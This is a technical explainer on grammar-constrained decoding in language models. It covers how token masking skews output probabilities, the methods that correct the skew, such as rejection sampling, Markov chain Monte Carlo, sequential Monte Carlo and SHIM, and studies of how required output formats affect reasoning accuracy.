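The same inequality limits the total distortion. Like masking, rejection sampling gives every valid output at least its original probability, since Z is at most 1. The masked and conditional distributions therefore overlap by at least Z, so the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − Z. For the 17 strings, this bound is 0.47 and the actual distance is 0.44. OpenAI's specially trained model followed complicated schemas 93% of the time without a mask. If that rate also holds for randomly sampled outputs, the distance on those schemas averages at most 0.07.

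### Measurements on Qwen3-8B

Nie and colleagues measured the distance for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. They used five small JSON languages, each with between 3 and 2,000 valid strings, so they could query the model at every valid prefix and calculate both distributions without sampling error.

| Fields | Valid strings | Total variation distance | Example of a shift, from conditional to masked |
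|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 3 | 0.188 | "error" rises from 8% to 27% |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.421 | Type "b" rises from 1.7% to 43.8% |
| Action and target | 18 | 0.174 | Probability moves between the values of several fields |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.681 | The likeliest path changes from "metrics" to "api" |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | "true" with code 000 rises from 1.0% to 12.1% |

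A program that counted the statuses would record more than three times as many errors as the conditional distribution would produce, even though every record would be valid. The result does not depend on one prompt, since the distance averaged 0.405 and never fell below 0.119 across three different wordings for the four smaller languages.

By the bound above, a distance of 0.681 means the unmasked model would write one of the 24 valid strings at most 32% of the time. These languages accept only one exact spelling of each object, so even a harmless extra space makes an output invalid. The distances would probably be smaller for a grammar that accepts the model's usual spacing, or for a model trained on the format.

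For balanced brackets, the paper reports two very different distances, 0.418 and 0.996. Both use the same grammar, which allows up to 16 brackets nested at most three deep and has 988 valid strings, including the empty one. The distances differ because they come from different models. The 0.418 is for a toy language model that Nie and colleagues used to make exact calculations easy. Masking raised the average length of that model's strings from 2.77 to 5.85 brackets. The distance also depends on the toy model's parameters, and averaged 0.319 across ten versions with different random parameters.

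The distance of 0.996, which is close to the maximum, is for Qwen3-8B. In a follow-up calculation, the model's chance of writing a balanced string and nothing else without masking was about 1 in 70 million, and nearly all of that chance came from ending immediately with an empty output. Samples from the conditional distribution are therefore almost always empty, while samples from the masked one almost always contain some brackets. A user who asked for brackets would prefer the masked output. A large distance shows that masking has changed the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, but the new probabilities may be no worse for the task.

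The gap can be large even without nesting. Nie and colleagues also tested strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, a language that a finite automaton with 496 states can describe. Their model writes 1 with a probability of 0.7 at every position. Masking lets the model write its 15 ones too early and then forces zeros until the end. In the conditional distribution, the first digit is 1 with a probability of only 0.482. The total variation distance between the masked and conditional distributions is 0.909.

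### Speculative decoding keeps the bias

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. Engineers call the method lossless because its output has the same distribution as the large model's own. With a grammar, however, the method preserves the large model's distribution after masking.

Suppose that, after masking, the large model gives `read` a probability of 0.7 and `delete` 0.3, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The decoder draws a token from the small model and accepts it with a probability equal to the large model's value divided by the small model's, or always if that ratio exceeds 1. It therefore always accepts `delete` and accepts `read` in 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5% of cases, so it outputs `read` with a probability of 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. In 10% of all draws, the decoder rejects `read` and replaces it with `delete`, because the small model gave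 `delete` a lower probability than the large model did. This raises the probability of `delete` from 0.2 to 0.3.

The procedure reproduces the large model's masked probabilities exactly, so the output still contains `delete` 30% of the time even if the conditional distribution gives it only 0.1. Nie and colleagues prove that the match is exact for any speculative decoder that uses the grammar only through the mask, applies the standard acceptance rule and correctly tracks the grammar when it discards tokens. They also sampled outputs from 33 combinations of models and grammars, and the results were always within a total variation distance of 0.007 from the masked distribution. Speculative decoding therefore leaves the bias unchanged. To remove it, the decoder would have to multiply the large model's probabilities by future validity before checking the draft.

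### Why exact correction is hard

Calculating future validity is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as how many ways there are to satisfy a set of conditions. Computer scientists do not expect any #P-hard problem to have an algorithm that is fast in all cases.

Nie and colleagues prove the result by turning a known counting problem into a question about future validity. The problem is to count the valid strings of length n for a given context-free grammar. If a model writes n symbols and gives all k symbols of the alphabet the same probability at every position, the future validity of a first symbol is the number of valid strings that start with it, divided by kⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying each first symbol's future validity by kⁿ⁻¹ and adding the results gives the count. For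 the five-digit strings, the future validities 1/16 and 1, each multiplied by 16, add up to 17. A fast way to calculate future validity would therefore also be a fast way to count valid strings, and this counting problem is known to be as hard as any in #P.

Counting a grammar's strings is hard in the worst case, when the grammar can build the same string in several ways, because a program that counts derivations then counts some strings more than once. When a grammar builds each string in only one way, as the deterministic grammars for most programming languages do, a program can count the strings quickly by combining counts for shorter parts.

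Exact calculation is harder with a real language model, even for simple grammars. For the strings of 30 digits, the model's probabilities were the same at every position, so the calculation needed only one value for each of the 496 states. In a neural network, each token's probability depends on all the text before it. Park and colleagues point out that the calculation then no longer splits into separate parts. Two prefixes can leave the grammar in the same state and still have different future validities, so an exact calculation has to query the model for each prefix. Nie and colleagues could do this for 2,000 strings, which share 4,232 prefixes and endings, but a free-text field of ten tokens has about 10⁵¹ possible token sequences with Llama 3's vocabulary. Algorithms that reduce the bias, such as the one in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), therefore rely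 on approximation.

### When the distortion matters

Alpay and Senturk prove that the total variation distance at a single step is at most √(½ ln Γ), where Γ is the ratio between the highest and the lowest future validity among the allowed tokens. If the highest is 10% above the lowest, their bound is 0.22, although the distance can't actually exceed about 0.024. Small differences at each step can still add up over a long output.

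Masking distorts the model's probabilities only slightly when the model would usually follow the format anyway. The distortion is also small inside an ordinary free-text field, because most tokens there leave the model about equally likely to finish the record correctly. If an application needs only one output and accepts any valid one, changes in the relative frequencies of valid outputs don't matter.

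The distortion can be severe when a grammar contains a short list of permitted values and the model is likely to start writing a value that is not on it. This is a problem for safety because short lists also give the strongest protection. Suppose an agent may send only `shopping.txt` and `report_draft.txt`, and a user asks for the final report. The model begins with `report_`, and the mask then forces it to send the draft, which is the wrong file, although the list still protects every other file. Adding a harmless action such as "none" helps only if the model chooses it before it writes `report_`.

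A developer can reduce the risk by listing the permitted values in the prompt, which makes the model less likely to start writing one that isn't permitted. The developer can also avoid permitted names that start like a plausible but forbidden value, especially for dangerous actions. Tests have to use the same mask as the deployed system. A test of the archive agent without a mask would show it choosing `move_to_trash` in about 1 of 80 calls, and would not reveal that the masked agent does so in 48.

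## Methods that recover the model's own probabilities

Careful prompts and names reduce the distortion that masking causes, but they don't remove it. To sample from the conditional distribution, a decoder has to estimate the future validity of each token or use a method that doesn't require it. Calculating future validity exactly is too hard in general, so most methods give up some accuracy, speed or generality.

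### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. It is exact and needs no estimate. It takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is again the probability that an unmasked output is valid. The archive agent's valid actions have a total probability of 0.412, so it needs about 2.4 attempts on average.

Stricter grammars make this impractical. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to write test scripts for SQLite, a database engine, under a grammar that required certain lines. Only 2 of 500 scripts were valid, or about one in every 250 attempts.

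Rejection sampling is not guaranteed to produce a permitted output in any fixed number of attempts, so developers set a limit. This limit can improve safety. If an attacker's text makes the model almost certain to write a forbidden action, masking still forces it to write a permitted one, even if the model assigns it a very low probability. Rejection sampling instead runs out of attempts, and the application can stop and ask the user.

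### ASAp

Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), which uses each output to improve the next. Like masking, it starts by assuming that every allowed token will lead to a valid output. During generation, it records each forbidden continuation it encounters and its probability under the model. It then subtracts that probability from the estimated probability that each prefix leading to the continuation will result in a valid output.

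In the example with 17 valid strings of five digits, suppose the first output is 00000. While generating it, the decoder rules out the prefixes 01, 001, 0001 and 00001. Subtracting their probabilities lowers the estimated future validity of a first 0 from 1 to the correct value, 1/16. From the second output on, ASAp samples exactly from the conditional distribution.

Few grammars are this easy. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares ASAp to sampling without replacement, because ASAp has to find each error before excluding it. This works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. But the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the output, and ASAp is then hardly better than rejection sampling.

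ASAp's estimates converge to the true future validities, but its sampling can get less accurate before it improves. Suppose a grammar has two equally likely branches with one valid string each, and the model completes the valid string 1% of the time after entering either branch. Masking samples the two strings with the correct equal probabilities because the future validities are equal. After one output, ASAp has corrected its estimate for the branch it visited to 0.01 but still uses 1 for the other, so it chooses the unvisited branch 99% of the time on the next sample.

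Park and colleagues report that ASAp often produced outputs that were more likely under the original model than those from masking. But on the SQLite task, 100 outputs from ASAp were further from the conditional distribution than outputs from plain masking. An application that needs a single tool call gains nothing from ASAp, since its first output comes from the same distribution as plain masking.

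In 2026, Parys and colleagues combined the record of errors with rejection sampling. Their decoder discards invalid outputs, so it is exact from the start, and the record only makes further failures rarer. If the first attempt in the five-digit example begins with 01, the decoder excludes all eight strings that begin that way, which raises the chance that the next attempt is valid from 17/32 to 17/24. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, the method still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

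### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with one valid output and repeatedly considers replacing it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* applies the standard version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to grammars. The first output w comes from ordinary masked decoding. At each step, the decoder keeps the beginning of w up to some randomly chosen position and generates the rest again under the mask. It accepts the new output w′ with the probability

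min(1, p(w′) × q(w | w′) / (p(w) × q(w′ | w)))

Here p is the unmasked model's probability, and q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current output is w. The target distribution uses the conditional probabilities p(w′) / Z and p(w) / Z, but Z cancels in their ratio, so the decoder doesn't need to compute it.

The paper tests three ways to choose the position. "Uniform" gives every position the same chance, "Priority" is more likely to choose positions where the model was uncertain, and "Restart" always generates a new output from the beginning. With Restart, the acceptance rule compares the ratio p(w) / m(w) for the two outputs, where m is the masked distribution. In the five-digit example, this ratio is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every string that starts with 1. The decoder therefore always accepts a move away from 00000 and accepts a move to it with probability 1/16.

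Two steps can be worked out by hand. The first output is 00000 with a probability of 1/2. After one step, the current output is 00000 in two cases. Either it was 00000 before and the new proposal is the same string, or it was another string and the decoder proposed and accepted 00000:

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/16 = 17/64, or about 0.266.

The second step starts from this value:

17/64 × 1/2 + 47/64 × 1/2 × 1/16 = 319/2048, or about 0.156.

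| Steps | Probability of 00000 | Each string starting with 1 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (masking) | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.441 |
| 1 | 0.266 | 0.046 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| Limit | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0 |

Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − Z, which is 15/32 here, so the distance is about 0.0002 after ten steps. With any grammar, a Restart step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − Z, because the chance of moving to a valid output w is at least p(w). This bound is weak when valid outputs are rare. For the SQLite scripts, it guarantees a reduction of only 0.4% per step, although the actual reduction may be larger.

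The current output is valid at every step, so the developer can stop at any time. The paper proves that the distance never increases and approaches zero, as long as the decoder always has some chance of restarting from the beginning. Each step requires generating one more output, or part of one.

Park and colleagues' tests included 15 problems that involve formulas about binary numbers. On these problems, ten steps of Restart reduced the divergence from the model's distribution to about a fifth of its value under masking. Uniform and Priority reduced it to a little under half. These figures are approximate because the measure covers only outputs that the samplers produced.

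### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several partial outputs, called particles, and shifts computation towards the promising ones before they are finished. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of steering language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* and reported that it takes about as much computation as beam search. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) developed it for code and other structured output in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*.

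Each particle grows by masked decoding and carries a weight. At every step, the decoder multiplies the weight by the total probability the model gave the allowed tokens. A particle that the mask has forced into an unlikely continuation therefore loses weight. The decoder occasionally resamples, drawing a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights.

With ten particles for the archive agent, six might begin with `move_to_` and four with `copy`. The only token allowed after `move_to_` is `trash`, which has a probability of 0.02, so each of those six particles gets a weight of 0.02. The other four keep a weight of 1. The trash action's share of the total weight is then 0.12/4.12, or 2.9%, which matches the conditional distribution, whereas masking alone gave it 60%.

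The result is approximate with a finite number of particles. With one particle, the method is the same as masking. With ten, all of them begin with `move_to_` about 0.6% of the time, and resampling then has no `copy` to choose. As the number of particles grows, the weighted outputs converge to the intended distribution.

Weights can also reflect checks that are too slow for a mask, because sequential Monte Carlo checks only its particles, while a mask must classify the whole vocabulary at every step. Loula and colleagues let developers supply any function that gives a partial output a nonnegative score, such as one that runs unfinished code on a test case or asks another language model to assess the output. For a refund tool, the function could look up the order's price and give any larger refund a score of zero. No fixed grammar can express this rule, because it depends on a database. If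 every particle scores zero, the decoder should return no output.

Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, a related method that Lipkin and colleagues published in 2025, also avoids computing the mask. Like the type-constrained decoder for TypeScript, it draws a token, tests it and draws again if the test fails. It also uses these attempts to estimate the total probability of the allowed tokens, so it can still weight the particles.

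Loula and colleagues tested their sequential Monte Carlo method on Python code for data science, SQL queries, goal inference and molecule design. With this method, small open models outperformed models more than eight times as large. It also needed a fifth to a tenth as many particles as methods that apply the constraints to finished outputs.

### Ctrl-G

Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks ahead using a hidden Markov model, which is simpler than the language model. The hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Ctrl-G trains it on text from the language model so that it roughly imitates the language model's probabilities.

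The constraint has to be a finite automaton. Because both the hidden Markov model and the automaton have finitely many states, a program can work backwards from the end of the output and calculate the probability of a valid completion for every combination of states. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Ctrl* that the computation required is proportional to n × D × H², where n is the length of the output, D the number of transitions in the automaton and H the number of hidden states. During generation, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the calculated probability of a valid completion.

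Tokens without a valid continuation get a value of zero, so the output is always valid, even if the hidden Markov model approximates the language model poorly. Its errors affect only the relative probabilities of valid outputs. The method can't handle formats with unlimited nesting because a finite automaton can't describe them.

Automata for complicated rules can also become enormous. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use Ctrl-G to plan a household robot's actions, with one automaton for the format and another for rules such as "open the dishwasher before putting a plate in it". A single automaton combining the two for a typical task would have 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory. Their system instead tracks the format token by token and the rules action by action, which reduces the memory to 1.6 gigabytes.

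### Looking one step ahead, or all the way

Nie and colleagues compare estimators of future validity that require very different amounts of computation. The one that requires the least, OneStep, adds up the probabilities of the tokens the grammar would allow after each candidate. It uses the probabilities from the current position to avoid running the model again for each candidate. In the five-digit example, only one digit, with probability 1/2, is allowed after a first 0, while both digits are allowed after a first 1. OneStep therefore lowers the probability of 00000 from 1/2 to 1/3, which is still far above 1/17.

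A rollout gives a better estimate. The model continues from the candidate token without a mask, and the decoder counts how often the result is valid. The table shows the results for the balanced brackets and the toy language model described earlier:

| Estimator | Distance from the conditional distribution | Extra model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| None (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| OneStep | 0.359 | 0 |
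| OneStep with the correct probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 4 rollouts per candidate | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| 8 rollouts per candidate | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | 0, after preparation |

The remaining 0.014 comes from estimating the distance with a finite sample. OneStep adds less than half a millisecond per token but is unreliable. On three small JSON languages, it increased the distance, in one case from 0.575 to 0.622, because the important choices lay more than one token ahead.

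Nie and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in estimating future validity. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, and the average future validity of the allowed tokens is b, the total variation distance at that step is at most δ / (b − δ). At the first digit of the example, where b is 17/32, an error of 0.01 gives a distance of at most 0.02. Where b is only 0.02, the same error gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Estimates therefore have to be most accurate where valid outputs are rarest and masking does the most damage.

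Exact calculation is possible for small finite languages, and it completely removed Qwen3-8B's distortion for the JSON languages with up to 2,000 strings. This is useful for safety because masking can distort probabilities most when the list of permitted values is short. For the archive agent, the decoder can calculate the model's probabilities for the complete values `copy` and `move_to_trash`, 0.4 and 0.012, and choose between them in that proportion. It has to repeat the calculation for each request because the probabilities depend on the prompt, but a handful of values requires only a few extra model runs.

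### Estimates from the parser

SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, learns the correction once for each grammar and language model. The parser and lexer that produce the mask already track the output's position in the grammar. In one of the paper's grammars, `bv` can begin the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`. After `bv`, the parser's state has not changed, because no operator is complete, but the lexer has narrowed the options to these three. SHIM uses both states and the candidate token to predict whether the output will be valid.

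SHIM trains on 1,000 outputs that the model generates without a mask. For every token in them, it records the parser state, the lexer state and whether the complete output was valid. It then fits a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict validity from the two states, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the predicted probability that the output will be valid. The mask still guarantees validity, but the predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate, because two prefixes with the same parser and lexer states can have different chances of leading to a valid output.

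Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The table gives averages over the grammars:

| Method | Divergence from the conditional distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp (at most 100 outputs) | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

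The logistic regression came closer than masking to the model's own probabilities on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster, probably because it led the model into fewer long, forced completions. Results were less consistent on four SQL queries, and masking was the closest on the only query that joined two tables. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output with the full SQL grammar.

The measure can miss dangerous outputs that masking makes much more likely, because Özgü and colleagues compared the distributions only on valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unmasked samples. If masking raises the probability of a dangerous output from one in a million to one in ten, that output will almost certainly be missing from the samples and so from the comparison. Such cases also provide little data for learning the predictions.

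### Training the model under the mask

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model instead of correcting its probabilities. During training, the model writes several outputs for each input under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. One part of the score measures how likely the output is given the input, without the mask's renormalisation, so unlikely tokens forced by the mask lower the score. The other part measures how well the frozen copy can reconstruct the input from the output, which penalises vague answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, without needing correct answers to learn from.

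After training, the model uses ordinary greedy decoding with the mask, with no added overhead. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, it averaged 9.8 points higher than the original model with the same mask. Both parts of the training score were necessary. For the largest model, training on reconstruction alone reduced accuracy at finding names in text from 75.2 to 59.7.

GrammarRL is not designed to match the original model's conditional distribution, and each new grammar requires new training. The trained model may also behave differently in other respects, so a developer would have to repeat any safety tests run on the original.

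### Comparison

| Method | Validity | Closeness to the conditional distribution | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Certain for accepted outputs | Exact | 1/Z attempts on average |
| ASAp | Certain | Exact in the limit, but can get worse first | Up to thousands of outputs |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Certain | Improves towards exact | Up to one output per step |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Certain, unless no particle survives | Exact in the limit | One output per particle |
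| Ctrl-G | Certain, for finite automata | Depends on the hidden Markov model | Training once per model, then a calculation per constraint |
| OneStep | Certain | Closer or further away | Under 0.5 ms per token |
| Exact calculation | Certain | Exact | A model run for every valid prefix |
| SHIM | Certain | Usually closer, without a guarantee | 1,000 outputs per grammar, then very little |
| GrammarRL | Certain | Not its aim | Training per grammar |

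Exact calculation is the natural choice for a tool call with a short list of actions. For a large grammar that many requests share, SHIM takes the least computation. Neither method protects against a model that gives a harmful action high probability. If an attacker's instruction has made `delete` the most likely valid action, it remains the most likely action in the conditional distribution.

Matching the model's own probabilities more closely does not always make answers more accurate. The best evidence that it helps comes from Loula and colleagues, who found that correcting the weights improved performance and that the best methods were also closest to the target distribution. But their target includes the semantic checks, so part of the gain comes from extra information about what makes an answer good. In household tasks tested by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, enforcing the format with Ctrl-G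 raised the share of completed subgoals only from 2.2% to 3.7%. Adding the rules about actions raised it to 70.5%.

Tuccio and colleagues made a more direct comparison using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They generated ten outputs per input and chose one by how well the model could reconstruct the input from it. They did this both with and without weights that correct the bias of masking. The correction raised the score from 48.8 to 51.1 for finding names and from 43.0 to 44.2 for classifying research abstracts, but lowered it from 34.6 to 30.2 for translation into a written form of sign language.

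The results for the SQLite scripts, which were meant to exercise as much of the database's code as possible in automated tests, are also mixed. Scripts from masking reached 28.3% of the code's branches, and those from ten steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo with Priority reached 33.7%. But among the three variants, those closer to the conditional distribution reached slightly fewer branches. Özgü and colleagues and Nie and colleagues measured fidelity but not accuracy. Recovering the model's probabilities improves the answers only if the model already prefers good valid outputs to bad ones, and Qwen3-8B's strings of brackets, which were almost always empty, show that it may not.

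## What required formats do to reasoning and abstention

A required format can make a model's answers worse in three ways. First, a prompt that asks for JSON changes the model's probabilities before any mask applies. Methods that recover those probabilities take the prompt as given, so answers can get worse even if the decoder samples perfectly from the conditional distribution. Second, enforcing the format with a mask may make answers worse. Third, the format may have no valid way to decline. If a record must label a customer's mood as positive or negative and the customer's message is missing, every valid record contains a made-up label. Many applications combine all three, so an experiment has to vary them separately to find out which one makes the answers worse.

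### The first reports of lost accuracy

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) published the first widely cited report that required formats can reduce accuracy. They compared prose answers with JSON answers, requested either in the prompt or through the provider's JSON mode. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.6% in prose, 49.3% when prompted for JSON and 29.9% in JSON mode. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, the scores were 56.7%, 25.2% and 1.8%, respectively.

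Field order explains much of the collapse on the letters task. The record had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and in JSON mode GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first every time, so it had to answer before it had worked anything out. Tam and colleagues classed JSON mode as constrained decoding, but OpenAI's JSON mode doesn't enforce a particular schema. A mask for a grammar with the reasoning field first would have prevented the model from putting the answer first.

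They later tried OpenAI's Structured Outputs, which does enforce a schema, with GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Prose | JSON requested | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

On all three tasks, enforcing the schema did at least as well as only requesting it, although most of the differences were smaller than the variation between prompt wordings.

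Some of the other losses were formatting failures. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on the maths problems when asked for JSON, but a parser could not read 60% of those responses. Required formats also raised some scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in prose and 84.9% in JSON mode when choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a language for typesetting documents). The tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. For the maths problems, all four formats put a reasoning section before the answer.

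Each model answered first in prose, with no mention of a format, then with a prompt that asked for the format, and finally with the same prompt plus a mask. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second is the effect of asking for the format, and any further drop is the effect of the mask. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers even if the format was broken, so formatting errors did not count as reasoning errors.

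Across the open models and the three reasoning tasks, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the prompt alone. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

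The table gives each model's accuracy in prose and the average change, in percentage points, when it had to use a format. (These averages cover several versions of the format prompt, some with examples and some without.)

| Model | Prose | Prompt only | Prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
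| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The mask has a small effect on average but a larger one in some cases. For JSON answers to the maths problems, the prompt lowered the six open models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points with the prompt alone and 22.8 with the prompt and mask together. Most tool calls use JSON, so developers who run small open models shouldn't assume that the mask is harmless.

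The figures also apply only when the prompt describes the format that the mask enforces. Lee and colleagues left out the condition with a mask and no mention of the format because it produced incoherent text. This fits the earlier advice to list the permitted values in the prompt, but following that advice can reduce accuracy, since the request for a format causes most of the accuracy loss.

Part of the reason is probably that models write less when they have to use a format. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs of answers, the formatted answer was shorter than the prose one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Among the answers whose length changed most, in either direction, more than 40% of those that had been correct in prose became wrong. The pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

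Three of the four closed models performed no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved on the logic puzzles, apparently because the template made them work through the clues more reliably. Structured output therefore does not inherently cause the loss, but four models, most of them small, are too few to show that closed models in general avoid it.

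GPT-5.4 nano did badly only with masks for formats other than JSON. On the maths problems, it lost 59.4 points with an XML mask and gained 2.2 with a JSON mask. Under the XML mask, it did no calculation and wrote fillers such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. These fillers were valid XML, so a format check would not have caught the problem. With the same prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

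### Writing the record too early

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, blames premature serialization, meaning that the model has to write the fields of a record before it has finished reasoning. A model with capacity to spare can do both at once, and a model near its limit cannot. To separate the format from the length of the instructions, Fan added a condition in which a long prompt asked for the same steps as the JSON schema but let the model answer in prose. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of a collection of competition maths problems:

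| Model | Short prompt, prose | Long prompt, prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test but none in the test by Lee and colleagues, mostly because the token limits differed. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers reached that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 84.0%, less than 5 points below its prose score. Fan's schema was also unusually heavy, with a description of 1,774 characters. With a light schema that had one reasoning field, Haiku did slightly better than in prose.

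The GPT-4o mini results are stronger evidence for Fan's explanation. None of the model's answers reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. The evidence from Sonnet is less secure. A later repetition of one test with the heavy schema gave 60% and 63%, compared with 93% originally. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service.

Schemas that leave out the reasoning cause a different problem. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with the light schema but 17.0% with a schema that had only an answer field. GPT-4o mini fell from 60% in prose to 10% when the developer's settings forced it to reply with a function call, because it then wrote the arguments without reasoning first. Fan did not test grammar masks, so these results concern prompts and the providers' settings.

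### Why reasoning first helps

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, doing them one after the other should prevent it. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, the model answered in prose and a second call converted the answer into the format. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points compared with writing the formatted answer directly. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and fell significantly in 2. In some cases the converted answers were more accurate than the original prose, by 7 points for Qwen3 8B on the science questions, so the second call sometimes does more than convert.

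The second way was switching on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes hidden reasoning before the visible output. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but 11 combinations got significantly worse. Thinking also did little for writing. When Qwen3 8B had to write in LaTeX, it lost 13.7 points of judged quality without thinking, 11.9 with thinking, and 6.1 with two calls.

Fan obtained a similar result within a single answer by telling the model to think first and format afterwards. This recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. The prompt was less than a third as long as the heavy schema prompt, so part of the recovery may come from simpler instructions.

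There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that a grammar with only finitely many valid answers limits what a model can compute if the mask applies from the first token. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of sequential work for each token. Earlier researchers had shown that a circuit in the class TC⁰ can do the work for one token. The depth of such a circuit stays the same however long the input is.
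2. If the grammar has finitely many strings, there is a fixed maximum number of tokens in an answer. A fixed number of these circuits in a row is still a circuit of fixed depth.
3. The model can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its training.

A grammar that allows only "yes" and "no" requires the model's first token to be its answer. The question might be whether Anna's employer can open a file through a chain of nested groups. Answering it means determining whether one point in a network can be reached from another along one-way links, a problem that most computer scientists believe lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer correctly for networks of every size under this grammar.

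Adding a reasoning part R in front of the original grammar G removes the limit:

`OUTPUT → R G`

For any computation with a given number of steps, Banerjee and colleagues construct a model that writes one step per token in R and then gives an answer from G. The whole output still belongs to a grammar.

The theorem matters here because a short list of permitted values, which gives the strongest protection, is a finite language. But the theorem is about inputs of unlimited size, and it implies little about any particular small problem. It also shows only that some model could use the reasoning part well, and a trained model may not. And it doesn't apply if the model has already reasoned in a hidden part of the output before the mask starts.

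CRANE, the decoder that the group built on this idea, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, `<<`. The mask then applies until the closing marker, `>>`. The table shows results on maths word problems in which the answer is a formula:

| Model | Direct answer, no mask | Mask from the start | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
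| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
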